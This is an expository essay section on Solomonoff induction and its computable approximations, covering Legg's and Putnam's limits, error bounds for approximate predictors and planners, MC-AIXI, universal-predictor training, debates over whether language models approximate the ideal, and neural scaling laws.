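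The theorem's bound is close to exact, because a predictor of little more than n bits can learn to predict any sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. Writing h down takes about n bits, and we can build it into the predictor. Before each prediction, the predictor runs all these programs side by side until h of them have printed far enough to include the next symbol. Programs that stall eventually fail to get that far, and the predictor rejects those whose output doesn't match the sequence observed so far. From some point on, every prediction is right. But no general procedure can find h, so the proof shows that these predictors exist without giving a way to build them.

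Legg's theorem is the most precise formal version of the claim that simple predictors lack the ideal predictor's universal power. It also separates giving a program more time from making it more complex. More time barely increases a program's complexity, because "stop after 10³⁰ steps" takes hardly more characters to write than "stop after 10²⁰ steps". The extra time may let the program learn many more sequences, including some complex ones, but a short program still can't learn *all* the sequences up to a high complexity.

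Scaling the data is different, because if a model ever had the power that Legg's theorem describes, most of the complexity the theorem requires would have to come from its data. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out its being very powerful. But anyone who had the training program, the training data and the random numbers used in training could regenerate those parameters, so the model's complexity is at most the combined length of the three. The training program is short, and the random numbers contain no information about the world.

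Legg also concluded that, beyond some level of complexity, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. Such a proof would also prove that the predictor itself has about that complexity, and Gregory Chaitin had shown that any consistent system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular object is complex. Anyone who built a very powerful predictor of this kind would therefore have to rely on evidence of its ability other than proof.

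### Getting closer without arriving

Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that an ideal may be worth approaching even if nobody can reach it. We can run every short program for a while, add up the probabilities so far, and then run the programs for longer. The estimated probability of a given sequence never falls as we do this, and it rises towards its true value.

A prediction, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approach the predictions themselves steadily from below. If one could, we could feed the predictor 1s until the program confirmed that the probability of another 1 had passed 1/2. This would eventually happen, because the ideal predictor learns the computable pattern 111…. We could then insert a 0, start a new run of 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable,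 but the predictor would give a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before every 0. Its predictions would never settle, which contradicts the theorem that it learns every computable pattern.

This argument does not rule out a weaker kind of approximation, in which a program produces a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right probability. But an estimate may be worse than the one before, and the program can never determine when it has reached the right value. A forecaster has to stop at one of these estimates to give an answer. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecasts come from a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody can program the forecaster.

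Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge.

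The convergence theorem requires two priors to assign zero probability to the same events, as all of Solomonoff's priors do. But a computable prior has to assign zero probability to the infinite sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, and a different computable prior may assign that sequence a positive probability. Laplace's rule and its patched version are an example, even though both follow Bayes' rule and receive the same data. After ten bits of 1010…, the patched predictor assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the next bit being a 1, and it soon assigns nearly all its probability to the pattern continuing forever. Laplace's rule still assigns 50% to the next bit being a 1, and on this sequence its predictions stay at or near 50% forever.

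Defenders could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that give zero probability to the same events. But these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of substantive assumption about the world that Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. Defenders could instead say that their real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can have an uncomputable prior.

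The dilemma bears on scaling because the effects of a design choice in a computable predictor may never disappear, however much data the predictor sees. This holds even if the predictor's computation grows with the data, as long as the growth follows a computable schedule. Two predictors with different designs might still agree on everything that people care about, but the convergence theorem for the ideal gives no reason to expect that they will.

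### Whether the ideal is a useful guide

Solomonoff thought his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg doubts that it could play this part in machine learning, either as a description of where the field is going or as advice to researchers.

He argues that the idea is empty as a description, because someone could have described whatever methods researchers came up with as a stage on the way to the ideal. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine and limit its running time so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. We just need a machine on which that method is the only program that produces any output within the limit. This works even for a spam filter or Laplace's rule.

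He finds the theory too weak to be of much use as advice. It favors none of the infinitely many versions of Solomonoff's predictor over the others, so researchers can't use it to choose which one to approximate, or to judge which approximations will work better in the near future. Any approximation they can run loses universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether "all this math" was needed for that.

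Sterkenburg would rather have researchers study each method's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns to others. A 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues found that a kind of neural network favours functions with short descriptions under a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he doesn't think that calling the bias a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior adds to the explanation. We would still need to know which kinds of data this preference suits.

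His first objection works because "approximation" is such a loose term. Someone who fixes the universal machine in advance and states how far a predictor may be from the ideal makes a claim that could be false. The objection about advice is harder to answer, since fixing the machine requires a reason to choose that one. But once the machine is fixed, we can at least ask what being close to the ideal would achieve.

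### Small errors on average, large errors in rare cases

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) answers that question for one measure of distance, the divergence η. Suppose we draw an environment, meaning a source of data, with probability equal to its weight in the mixture, and the environment then generates a sequence. The mixture is the best possible predictor of such data, and η is the number of bits by which another predictor's expected total loss exceeds the mixture's. Training a model on such data with log loss would reduce η, but a limited model trained imperfectly would not reduce it to zero.

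On average, a small divergence adds little error. If we weight each environment as the mixture does, the approximation's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η. With η = 0.01 bits, the excess is less than 0.007 over the entire run.

The guarantee for a single environment is much weaker. If the environment has weight w, the approximation's total squared error is at most

1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

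where 1.10 is a rounded constant. The exact mixture has a bound of 0.69 × log₂(1/w), with no second term. The table gives both bounds for η = 0.01.

| Weight of the environment | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11,000 |

Li and Teng add up the squared errors for both possible values of each bit, so predicting 50% when the next bit is certain adds an error of 1/2. A predictor that did this for 22,000 bits would accumulate an error of 11,000. The approximation is almost as good as the ideal for an environment of weight 1/2, but its guarantee is hundreds of times worse than the ideal's for an environment of weight one in a million, even though the predictor and its divergence are the same.

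A simple construction shows that this upper bound isn't far off. Suppose an environment always produces the same sequence, and the mixture gives the sequence's opening stretch a probability of one in a million. We can alter the mixture so that, after this opening, it assigns 50% probability to each of the next 10,000 bits of the sequence. Each altered prediction contributes at most 1 bit when the opening occurs, and the opening has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture, so the divergence is at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But the opening always occurs in this environment, so the 10,000 altered predictions are all useless there and add 5,000 to the total error.

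The problem is much worse with Solomonoff's own weights, which give a program of only about 20 bits a weight of one in a million. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the ideal predictor's total error was at most 347. With a divergence of 0.01, the second term in the approximation's bound is about 10²⁹⁹, too large to guarantee anything. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur in infinitely many environments, though each environment may require a different approximation.

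Li and Teng suggest that the contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but can do badly in unusual situations. That is plausible, but the paper has no experiments on language models and doesn't show that any real model is close to a universal mixture. Li and Teng also used AI tools to develop and draft all of their proofs, which they say they checked and revised. The construction with the rare opening, at least, is short enough to check by hand.

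If we test a predictor on a family of environments, the bound on its average error depends on the family's combined weight. Even if each environment is rare, with a weight of one in a million, the η/w term uses 1% when the family makes up 1% of the mixture. Developers can therefore improve the guarantee for a neglected kind of task by giving it a larger share of the training data, through targeted sampling or synthetic examples. This requires deciding which tasks matter, which isn't necessary with the ideal predictor.

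The choice of universal machine matters here too. If translating between two machines takes c bits, a predictor close to the mixture for one machine has a bound relative to the other that includes a term proportional to 4ᶜη. A 10-bit translation program therefore multiplies η by about a million, so closeness to one version of the ideal may guarantee little about closeness to another.

Putnam's argument also limits these results. Suwandi proves that no computable predictor stays within a fixed divergence of a universal mixture as the sequences get longer. The sequence that defeats the predictor is computable, so the mixture gives it some weight w, and after H bits the divergence is at least 0.68wH − 1. If the mixture is universal, a bound that assumes a small η over an infinite run therefore applies to no computable predictor, though it can still apply to one over a fixed length. The limit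 may also matter only for very long sequences, because the defeating sequence is about as complex as the predictor. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, w is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and Suwandi's bound stays below zero for any length of data that could exist.

### When the predictor also chooses actions

Suwandi extended Li and Teng's analysis to an agent that uses an approximate predictor to plan. Its errors now depend on how little weight a task has in the mixture and how uncommon the agent's actions were in the training data.

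The effects of a task's low weight and an action's rarity in training can multiply. Suppose a task has a weight of one in a million, and the agent always takes a course of action that appeared in only one in a hundred training episodes. With η = 0.01, the important term in the bound rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments in a single universal mixture can produce errors of this order, and that a suitable computable predictor can make them. Whether the effects multiply depends on what the agent has already observed. If everything it has seen would look the same in every other environment, the task's low weight does not matter, because all the environments provide training for that situation. The low weight starts to matter when the observations reveal which task it is.

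In one of Suwandi's examples of a planner favoring plans that its predictor gets wrong, an agent makes, say, 20 choices between 0 and 1, then either gets a reward or doesn't. Every series of choices has a 1/2 chance of a reward, except that choosing 0 every time has only a 1/4 chance. The approximate predictor is right about everything else but gives that one series a 3/4 chance. Training data from random choices would include the series about once in a million episodes, so the divergence is less than a millionth of a bit. The agent still picks that series every time, because it has the highest predicted chance of a reward. "Always choose 0" is also about as simple as a plan can be, so a preference for simple plans would not protect the agent.

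A small divergence can still guarantee good decisions if the best option is clearly the best. Suppose an agent chooses among a finite number of policies, the mixture values the best policy at least 0.1 above any worse one on a scale from 0 to 1, and no policy reaches any situation more than 100 times as often as the training data did. The agent is then certain to pick a policy as good as the best if the divergence is below 0.00007 bits, which is a demanding condition but much weaker than perfect prediction.

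Near a tie, the ideal and its approximation can behave very differently. Suwandi considers two equally likely environments, one in which action 0 is rewarded and one in which action 1 is. The exact planner values both actions equally and breaks the tie by choosing 0. The approximate planner chooses 1 because of a tiny error in that action's favour. They do equally well on average, but in the environment that rewards 0, the exact planner always succeeds and the approximate one always fails, however small the error.

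This is relevant to a proposed safety measure in which an agent hands control to a human mentor when it estimates that its prospects are poor. In the example, both planners' estimates are high enough that neither calls the mentor. Checking that an approximate agent asks for help at the same times as the ideal one would therefore not show that it is equally safe between those requests.

### Why being near an ideal may not help

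Economists encountered the same problem long before these theorems about approximate predictors. In their 1956 paper on the theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

Suppose buyers would pay 10 − Q for the Qth unit of a product, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of pollution damage to the neighbours. The best output is 4 units, where the price buyers will pay equals the full cost of 6. An ideal market would have competition and a charge for pollution. An unregulated monopoly with neither also produces 4 units, because it holds back output to keep the price up. Introducing competition without a charge for pollution fixes one of the two faults, but output rises to 8 and the net benefit to everyone falls from 8 to zero.

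Given Lipsey and Lancaster's result, we can't assume that resembling an ideal in more respects is an improvement. Anyone who claims that it is has to argue for the particular case. The result doesn't imply that approximations are generally useless.

Philosophers have found cases where such an argument succeeds. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied people with incoherent degrees of belief, which break the rules of probability. Nobody is perfectly coherent, so they asked whether becoming less incoherent brings some of the known benefits of perfect coherence. They showed that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, if the measures of incoherence and inaccuracy are suitably matched.

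For example, suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will not. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, it is 0.52 whether it rains or not. Moving both figures to 50% makes the beliefs coherent and lowers the penalty to 0.50 in either case. This is the nearest coherent pair by squared distance. If we instead measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, 60% for rain and 40% for no rain is equally near, since both moves change the figures by 20 points in total. But moving to 60% and 40% raises the penalty to 0.72 if it stays dry, so it can make the person less accurate.

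Li and Teng's divergence is a good distance for judging average error but a poor one if every kind of task matters. One remedy they propose is to measure the divergence separately in each category of task and train the model to reduce the largest, which developers can do if the training data are labelled by category. The average excess error in each category is then at most 0.69 times the divergence in that category, however rare the category is. The model doesn't need the labels after training, but someone has to define the categories beforehand, and the model can still do badly on a rare task within a large category.

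## Systems built or described as approximations to the ideal predictor

Looking at particular systems makes it easier to judge whether an approximation keeps enough of the ideal's power. Researchers have derived one agent directly from AIXI's equation and trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's mixture. Others argue that ordinary language models approximate the mixture, although nobody designed them to.

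### A working version of AIXI

AIXI learns with a mixture over all computable environments and plans by searching every possible future. The mixture is uncomputable and the search is far too slow. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces the mixture with context-tree weighting and the full search with one that samples possible futures.

Context-tree weighting predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are *suffix trees*, which sort histories by how they end. One small tree distinguishes histories that end in 1, in 00 and in 10. For each ending, or context, the tree counts the bits that have followed it and estimates the probability of a 1 as (ones + ½)/(total + 1). This is nearly Laplace's rule, applied separately in each context. The separate counts make it possible to learn the alternating sequence 101010…, which Laplace's rule alone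 never learns. After ten bits, a tree that uses only the last bit gives the correct next bit a probability of 90%, because a 1 followed each of the first four 0s.

The method mixes all the trees up to a chosen depth and gives smaller trees more weight. At depth 5 there are already 458,330 trees. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the number of trees has more than 10²⁸ digits. The mixture is still quick to compute because the trees share their parts. At any context c, a tree either stops or looks one bit further back, which splits c into the longer contexts 0c and 1c. The probability that the mixture gives to all the bits seen in context c is therefore

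P(c) = ½ × (probability from counting in c) + ½ × P(0c) × P(1c)

Contexts at the maximum depth use only their counts. Each new bit affects one context of each length, from zero up to the maximum depth, so a depth of 96 requires 97 updates per bit. The result is exactly the weighted sum over all the trees, and the regret bound holds for each tree by the same proof as for Solomonoff's mixture. The agent's trees use actions as context but do not have to predict them, unlike the joint mixture that Wyeth and Hutter studied.

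The planning method also greatly reduces computation. One test environment has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, so a full search 8 cycles ahead would cover 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, futures, even without counting different rewards. The agent instead uses its trees to simulate a few hundred or a few thousand futures, concentrating on actions that have done well in earlier simulations. With unlimited simulations, its estimates would converge to those of the full search.

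Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine environments. The table shows its average reward per cycle in eight of them, measured over 5,000 cycles after a period of learning.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Cycles of learning | Search time per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1d maze | Find the goal in a row of four cells, with no useful observations | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese in a maze where some cells look alike | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
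| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then pick one of two doors | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand before opening a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | Find a corner, with no useful observations | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | Play an opponent who moves at random | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Play an opponent with one predictable habit | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
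| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert strategy | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a win gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent did at least as well as two rival general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues compared them. The tree search was important in the extended tiger problem, where a simpler planner scored −0.97. With that planner, scores on the other problems fell by at most 0.05.

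The ninth environment was a version of the video game Pacman in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. Its score rose with more experience and more search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic about scaling it up.

### What the hypothesis class had shrunk to

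The agent's hypotheses included only environments that suffix trees of limited depth can describe, rather than all computable environments. There are many such trees, but they all predict from a fixed number of recent bits. For example, a short program can print the sequence 101001000..., in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last, so Solomonoff's mixture would learn it. But once the runs are longer than 96, the last 96 bits are all 0s both in the middle of a run and at its end. A tree of depth 96 therefore can't predict when the next 1 is due, however long it trains.

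In Pacman, the actions, observations and rewards take up 26 bits per cycle, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles. Events from five cycles ago can affect the counts in the trees but can't serve as context for a prediction. This short memory may explain why, as Veness and colleagues report, the agent sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

The theorems about the agent have the same limits. If the next percept depends by a fixed rule on a bounded number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the total squared error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles. Veness and colleagues also argued, though not with full rigor, that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in such environments if no mistake is permanent. They expected the agent to do badly outside this class of environments and called it unrealistic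 to think that it could cope with real-world images or sound.

The agent's planning was also weaker than AIXI's. AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the reward it gives up, but this agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to work that out. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time, and nearly all of the time at first.

The project is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm, which had been in doubt. More computation would have allowed deeper trees and longer searches, but the hypotheses would still have been suffix trees. To widen the class of hypotheses, Veness and colleagues proposed replacing "the last D bits" with a list of yes-or-no questions about the history, or mixing the trees with other kinds of model. Someone would have to choose the questions or models, and this choice would determine what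 the agent could learn.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to approximate Solomonoff's mixture without choosing a narrow class by hand. They trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. Solomonoff's mixture gives each output the probability that a random program would print it, so it has the lowest possible expected log loss on such data. A network would converge to the mixture if it had endless data, could represent the mixture, and could find that representation in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

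Some programs run forever, so the team limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. The programs were written in a simple language with seven instructions. The team tested five kinds of network in three sizes and trained each on 64 million sequences. They also trained networks on data from random suffix trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

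On the suffix-tree data, the largest Transformer, a network of the kind behind most language models, matched context-tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for that data. So a network can learn from examples to predict as well as the method that Veness and colleagues had built into their system. The largest Transformer also did best on the algorithmic tasks.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss on the output of the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit. The ideal predictor's loss on an output is at most the length in bits of any program that prints it. For each output, they used the length of the program that generated it, after removing useless instructions. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. This is a real achievement, because the limit depends on the generating program, which the networks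 never saw. But the limit is loose, and the ideal predictor's loss also lies somewhere below it, so the comparison does not show how close the networks came to the ideal.

Evidence of transfer was weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues took networks trained only on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. The team reported a small increase in the Transformers' accuracy on the algorithmic tasks. On the suffix-tree data, LSTMs, an older kind of network, transferred best. The baseline was uniform random guessing, which is easy to beat.

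The Transformers also failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, for both suffix-tree data and algorithmic tasks. The errors of Solomonoff's predictor shrink toward zero as a sequence from a computable source continues, but a network that fails when a sequence becomes longer than its training examples lacks this property.

Another difficulty is that random programs rarely do anything people care about. The chance that one would print Shakespeare or play chess is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that language models have an advantage because their training data come from people and match human tasks much better. They suggest combining such data with data generated by random programs.

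Li and Teng have since given a theoretical reason to think that adding random-program data could help with important tasks that are rare in ordinary data. Their theorem also shows why random programs alone may not be enough. If a task is up to C times as common in use as in training, the part of their error bound due to imperfect training grows in proportion to C, and C would be astronomically large for chess if the training data were only random programs.

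Another follow-up, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), explores what the ideal version of such training would be. It describes a predictor that mixes over many universal priors and so also learns which one its data come from. This predictor is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's, and the paper acknowledges that any suggestions it offers for practice may be just as impractical.

### The argument that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

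Grau-Moya and colleagues remark that language models' ability to learn a task from a few examples could be seen as a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei claim to prove that such an approximation exists.

In their proof, Wan and Mei build programs around a trained language model. Arithmetic coding with the model can compress a text x into a file whose length is about the model's log loss on x. For each random seed, they combine the model, the file, the number of steps needed to decode it and the seed into one program. The program prints x and then uses the seed to sample a continuation.

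Solomonoff's M(x) adds up 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x, so Wan and Mei's programs contribute part of the sum. This part, M̄(x), can't exceed M(x), and it grows as the model's loss falls, because the compressed file gets shorter. Wan and Mei conclude that training brings M̄ closer to M. They also derive that M̄'s next-token prediction approximately equals the model's, after a factor that is the same for every token cancels out.

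"Approximates" here means only that M̄ rises while staying below M, which doesn't establish how large the remaining gap is. Zenil and colleagues object that the construction doesn't show that all the other programs contribute little. They note that Wan and Mei explicitly assume, in a later version of the argument, that M̄ is already close to M.

Much weaker predictors also pass this test. Suppose we replace the language model with Laplace's rule and let x be the first 100 bits of 101010…. Laplace's rule has a log loss of about 103 bits on this text, so M̄(x) is at most about 2⁻¹⁰³. If a 20-bit program prints the alternating pattern, M(x) is at least 2⁻²⁰, so the programs built on Laplace's rule contribute at most about one part in 10²⁵ of M(x). A predictor that never learns and always says 50% would have a log loss of 100 bits, so switching to it would make M̄(x) about eight times larger.

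The choice of universal machine also matters. Wan and Mei build the model's weights into the machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of a program. The theory permits this, but on a machine without the weights built in, each program might have to be billions of bits longer. The same freedom to choose the machine let Sterkenburg count almost any prediction method as an approximation.

Based on their theory, Wan and Mei also recommend that when people give a language model a few examples of a task, they choose ones where the model has little confidence in the correct answer. They report that on tasks such as spam detection, this worked better than choosing high-confidence examples, particularly for smaller models. The advice may be useful, but its success is weak evidence for the theory, because many accounts of learning imply that hard examples teach more than easy ones.

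### The argument that they only fit their data

Zenil and colleagues ask whether minimising log loss is enough, by itself, to make a model a Solomonoff predictor, and they answer no. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the model's, then

expected log loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the irreducible entropy of the data. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model Q is from the data distribution P, and it is zero when they match. The best model therefore reproduces whatever distribution its developers supply, and if they duplicate half the documents, the best model changes too. The formula does not list programs or favour short ones, and more computation only brings the model closer to the supplied distribution.

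The paper's title calls language models "Shannon" compressors, after Claude Shannon, whose information theory measures statistical regularity. The digits of pi show how this differs from Solomonoff's approach. They look statistically random, so a compressor that relies on frequencies and repetition can't compress them. But a short program prints them, so Solomonoff's mixture would learn to predict them.

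This argument is about the training objective and does not show what a trained network has learned. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a procedure resembling Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks with the ordinary log-loss objective, and the preference for short programs came from the training data. A network's design may also make it favour some patterns over others. In the revised version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues therefore treat the two arguments as compatible. Wan and Mei show what someone can build around a trained model, while Zenil and colleagues show what the objective guarantees on its own.

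### Testing language models as mixtures

Zenil and colleagues also compared 26 versions of trained language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, against a simple counting rule of the kind found inside context trees. The models had to predict digits in sequences from a class of 177,591 programs. By the regret bound, a mixture that gives some predictor a weight of 0.10 can never do worse than that predictor by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

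None of the models stayed within the limit. After 24 symbols, they trailed the counting rule by 4.5 bits for the best model to 128 for the worst, with a median of 36.5. On longer sequences of 256 symbols, the gap for the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the counting rule a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. Others kept falling further behind. The results did not show that larger models came closer to a mixture over programs.

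The failure depends partly on the choice of 0.10. Solomonoff's mixture sets a predictor's weight by the length of its shortest program. If that program were 130 bits long, even a deficit of 128 bits would be allowed. A model that kept falling behind forever couldn't be any such mixture, but 256 symbols can't show whether a model would do so. Sequences like these may also be rare in the models' training text, and under Li and Teng's results, a predictor that is good on average can still do badly on rare kinds of data. Zenil and colleagues don't extend their verdict to the newest systems. They name Fable and Astra as examples of frontier developers' systems that incorporate symbolic methods, which makes them better candidates, though still limited ones.

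A stronger version of Wan and Mei's claim could support conclusions about general ability. Someone would have to specify a class of texts and a number c, and prove that M̄ is at least M/2ᶜ on every text in the class. The model's total loss on those texts would then exceed any computable rival's by at most about c bits plus the length of the rival's program. This would be a powerful guarantee if c were small and the class included many kinds of unfamiliar problems. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for a language model, and Putnam's argument rules it out for the class of all texts.

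Such a guarantee would still apply only to log loss, and lower log loss does not always come with the other abilities people want. In another of Zenil and colleagues' experiments, context-tree weighting predicted the next bit substantially better than a Transformer did, but it was no better at extrapolating beyond the range of the training data or at recovering the exact rule that produced the data.

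Veness and colleagues' agent directly replaces AIXI's mixture with context-tree weighting, which can learn only patterns that depend on a limited number of recent bits. Nobody derived the Transformer from AIXI, but with suitable training data it predicted those patterns just as well. A system's derivation from a universal ideal is therefore poor evidence of how much it can learn. To defend the approximation premise for a language model, we would need to know which patterns its architecture can express and which of those it can learn from its training text.

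## Next-token prediction as the system to scale

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text. Defenders of scaling think this is enough to produce general intelligence, because people write about nearly everything they know, and understanding a text makes it easier to predict. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern calls this the pretraining thesis and follows an imaginary model through its training.

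| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What it writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How common each letter is | Gibberish |
| 3–4 | Words, punctuation and plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together | Related words that don't add up to sentences |
| About 2 | Some grammar and simple relations | "Jefferson was President after Washington", or sometimes the reverse |
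| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people use to predict text | Text that could pass for a person's |

The figures are illustrations based on gwern's experience with small networks that predicted one character at a time, and the order of the stages is more important. A model learns letter frequencies almost at once because they help with every character. It learns the spelling of a particular word later because that helps only when the word comes up. Late in training, the remaining mistakes are rare and often involve details far apart in the text. For example, a model might describe someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead.

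Such mistakes hardly affect the average loss. One of gwern's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't predict which pronoun fits gives each a probability of 1/2, which adds 1 bit of loss. If this happens once every 50 characters, it adds 0.02 bits per character to the average, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun immediately.

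Rarer abilities lower the average loss even less. Suppose that being able to spot a flaw in a proof raises the probability of the right continuation from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, which saves 10 bits each time the ability is needed. If it is needed once in a million characters, it lowers the average loss by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001 bits per character. If such passages are scattered at random, a test text of a million characters has a 37% chance of containing none.

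Gwern takes this to mean that the last bits are the deepest, because once a model has learned everything easy, it can improve only by getting causes, motives and logic right. People similarly differ little at easy tasks, such as picking up a mug of tea, but a few unusual decisions in a lifetime can put someone in prison.

But rare patterns aren't always deep. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information. Memorising one that appears once every 3.3 million characters lowers the average loss by the same 0.00001 bits as learning to spot flawed proofs. Late in training, the remaining loss comes from both kinds of pattern, and the average doesn't show which kind the model will learn next. One of gwern's own doubts was that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

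### Predicting what the author knew

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in interviews in 2023. He imagined a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. A model would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues to predict the name, so Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. His example also shows that such understanding may reduce the training loss very little. With eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces the total loss by 3 bits, or 0.000006 bits per character in a novel 500,000 characters long.

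Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can choose 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, no known method could do this in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists report a result they have observed, but a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. Prediction can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky did not claim that existing models had mastered the task.

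In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argues that the most capable author does not limit what a model trained on millions of authors could learn. Each author's text reveals only part of the world, but the model can combine these parts and could learn "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum". Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that happen under those laws. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern prefers to describe the model as an agent that plays many roles. On either view, a model that writes as a poor chess player might also be able to write as a good one, so one sample of its text is weak evidence of what it can do.

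All these versions describe what a very good predictor would have to know. To find out whether larger models become that good at predicting, researchers have measured how loss falls with scale.

### Scaling laws and the floor beneath them

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss in nats per token was close to

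L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Under this formula, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten reduces it by about 16%. Similar formulas held for data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

The formula can't hold forever, because it takes the loss toward zero and text is partly random. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) adds a floor:

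L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results of training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model size and unlimited data, and the paper treats it as the irreducible entropy of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted value of E as about 1.69 nats per token.

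The formula also explains why increasing only model size or only data eventually stops helping. If the model is too small for its data, the second term dominates and more data hardly help. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that fell noticeably short of the trend set by smaller versions. Kaplan and colleagues' results had implied that, with ten times the computation, a model should be about 5.4 times larger but trained on only about 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 paper recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. To test this, its researchers used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size and trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

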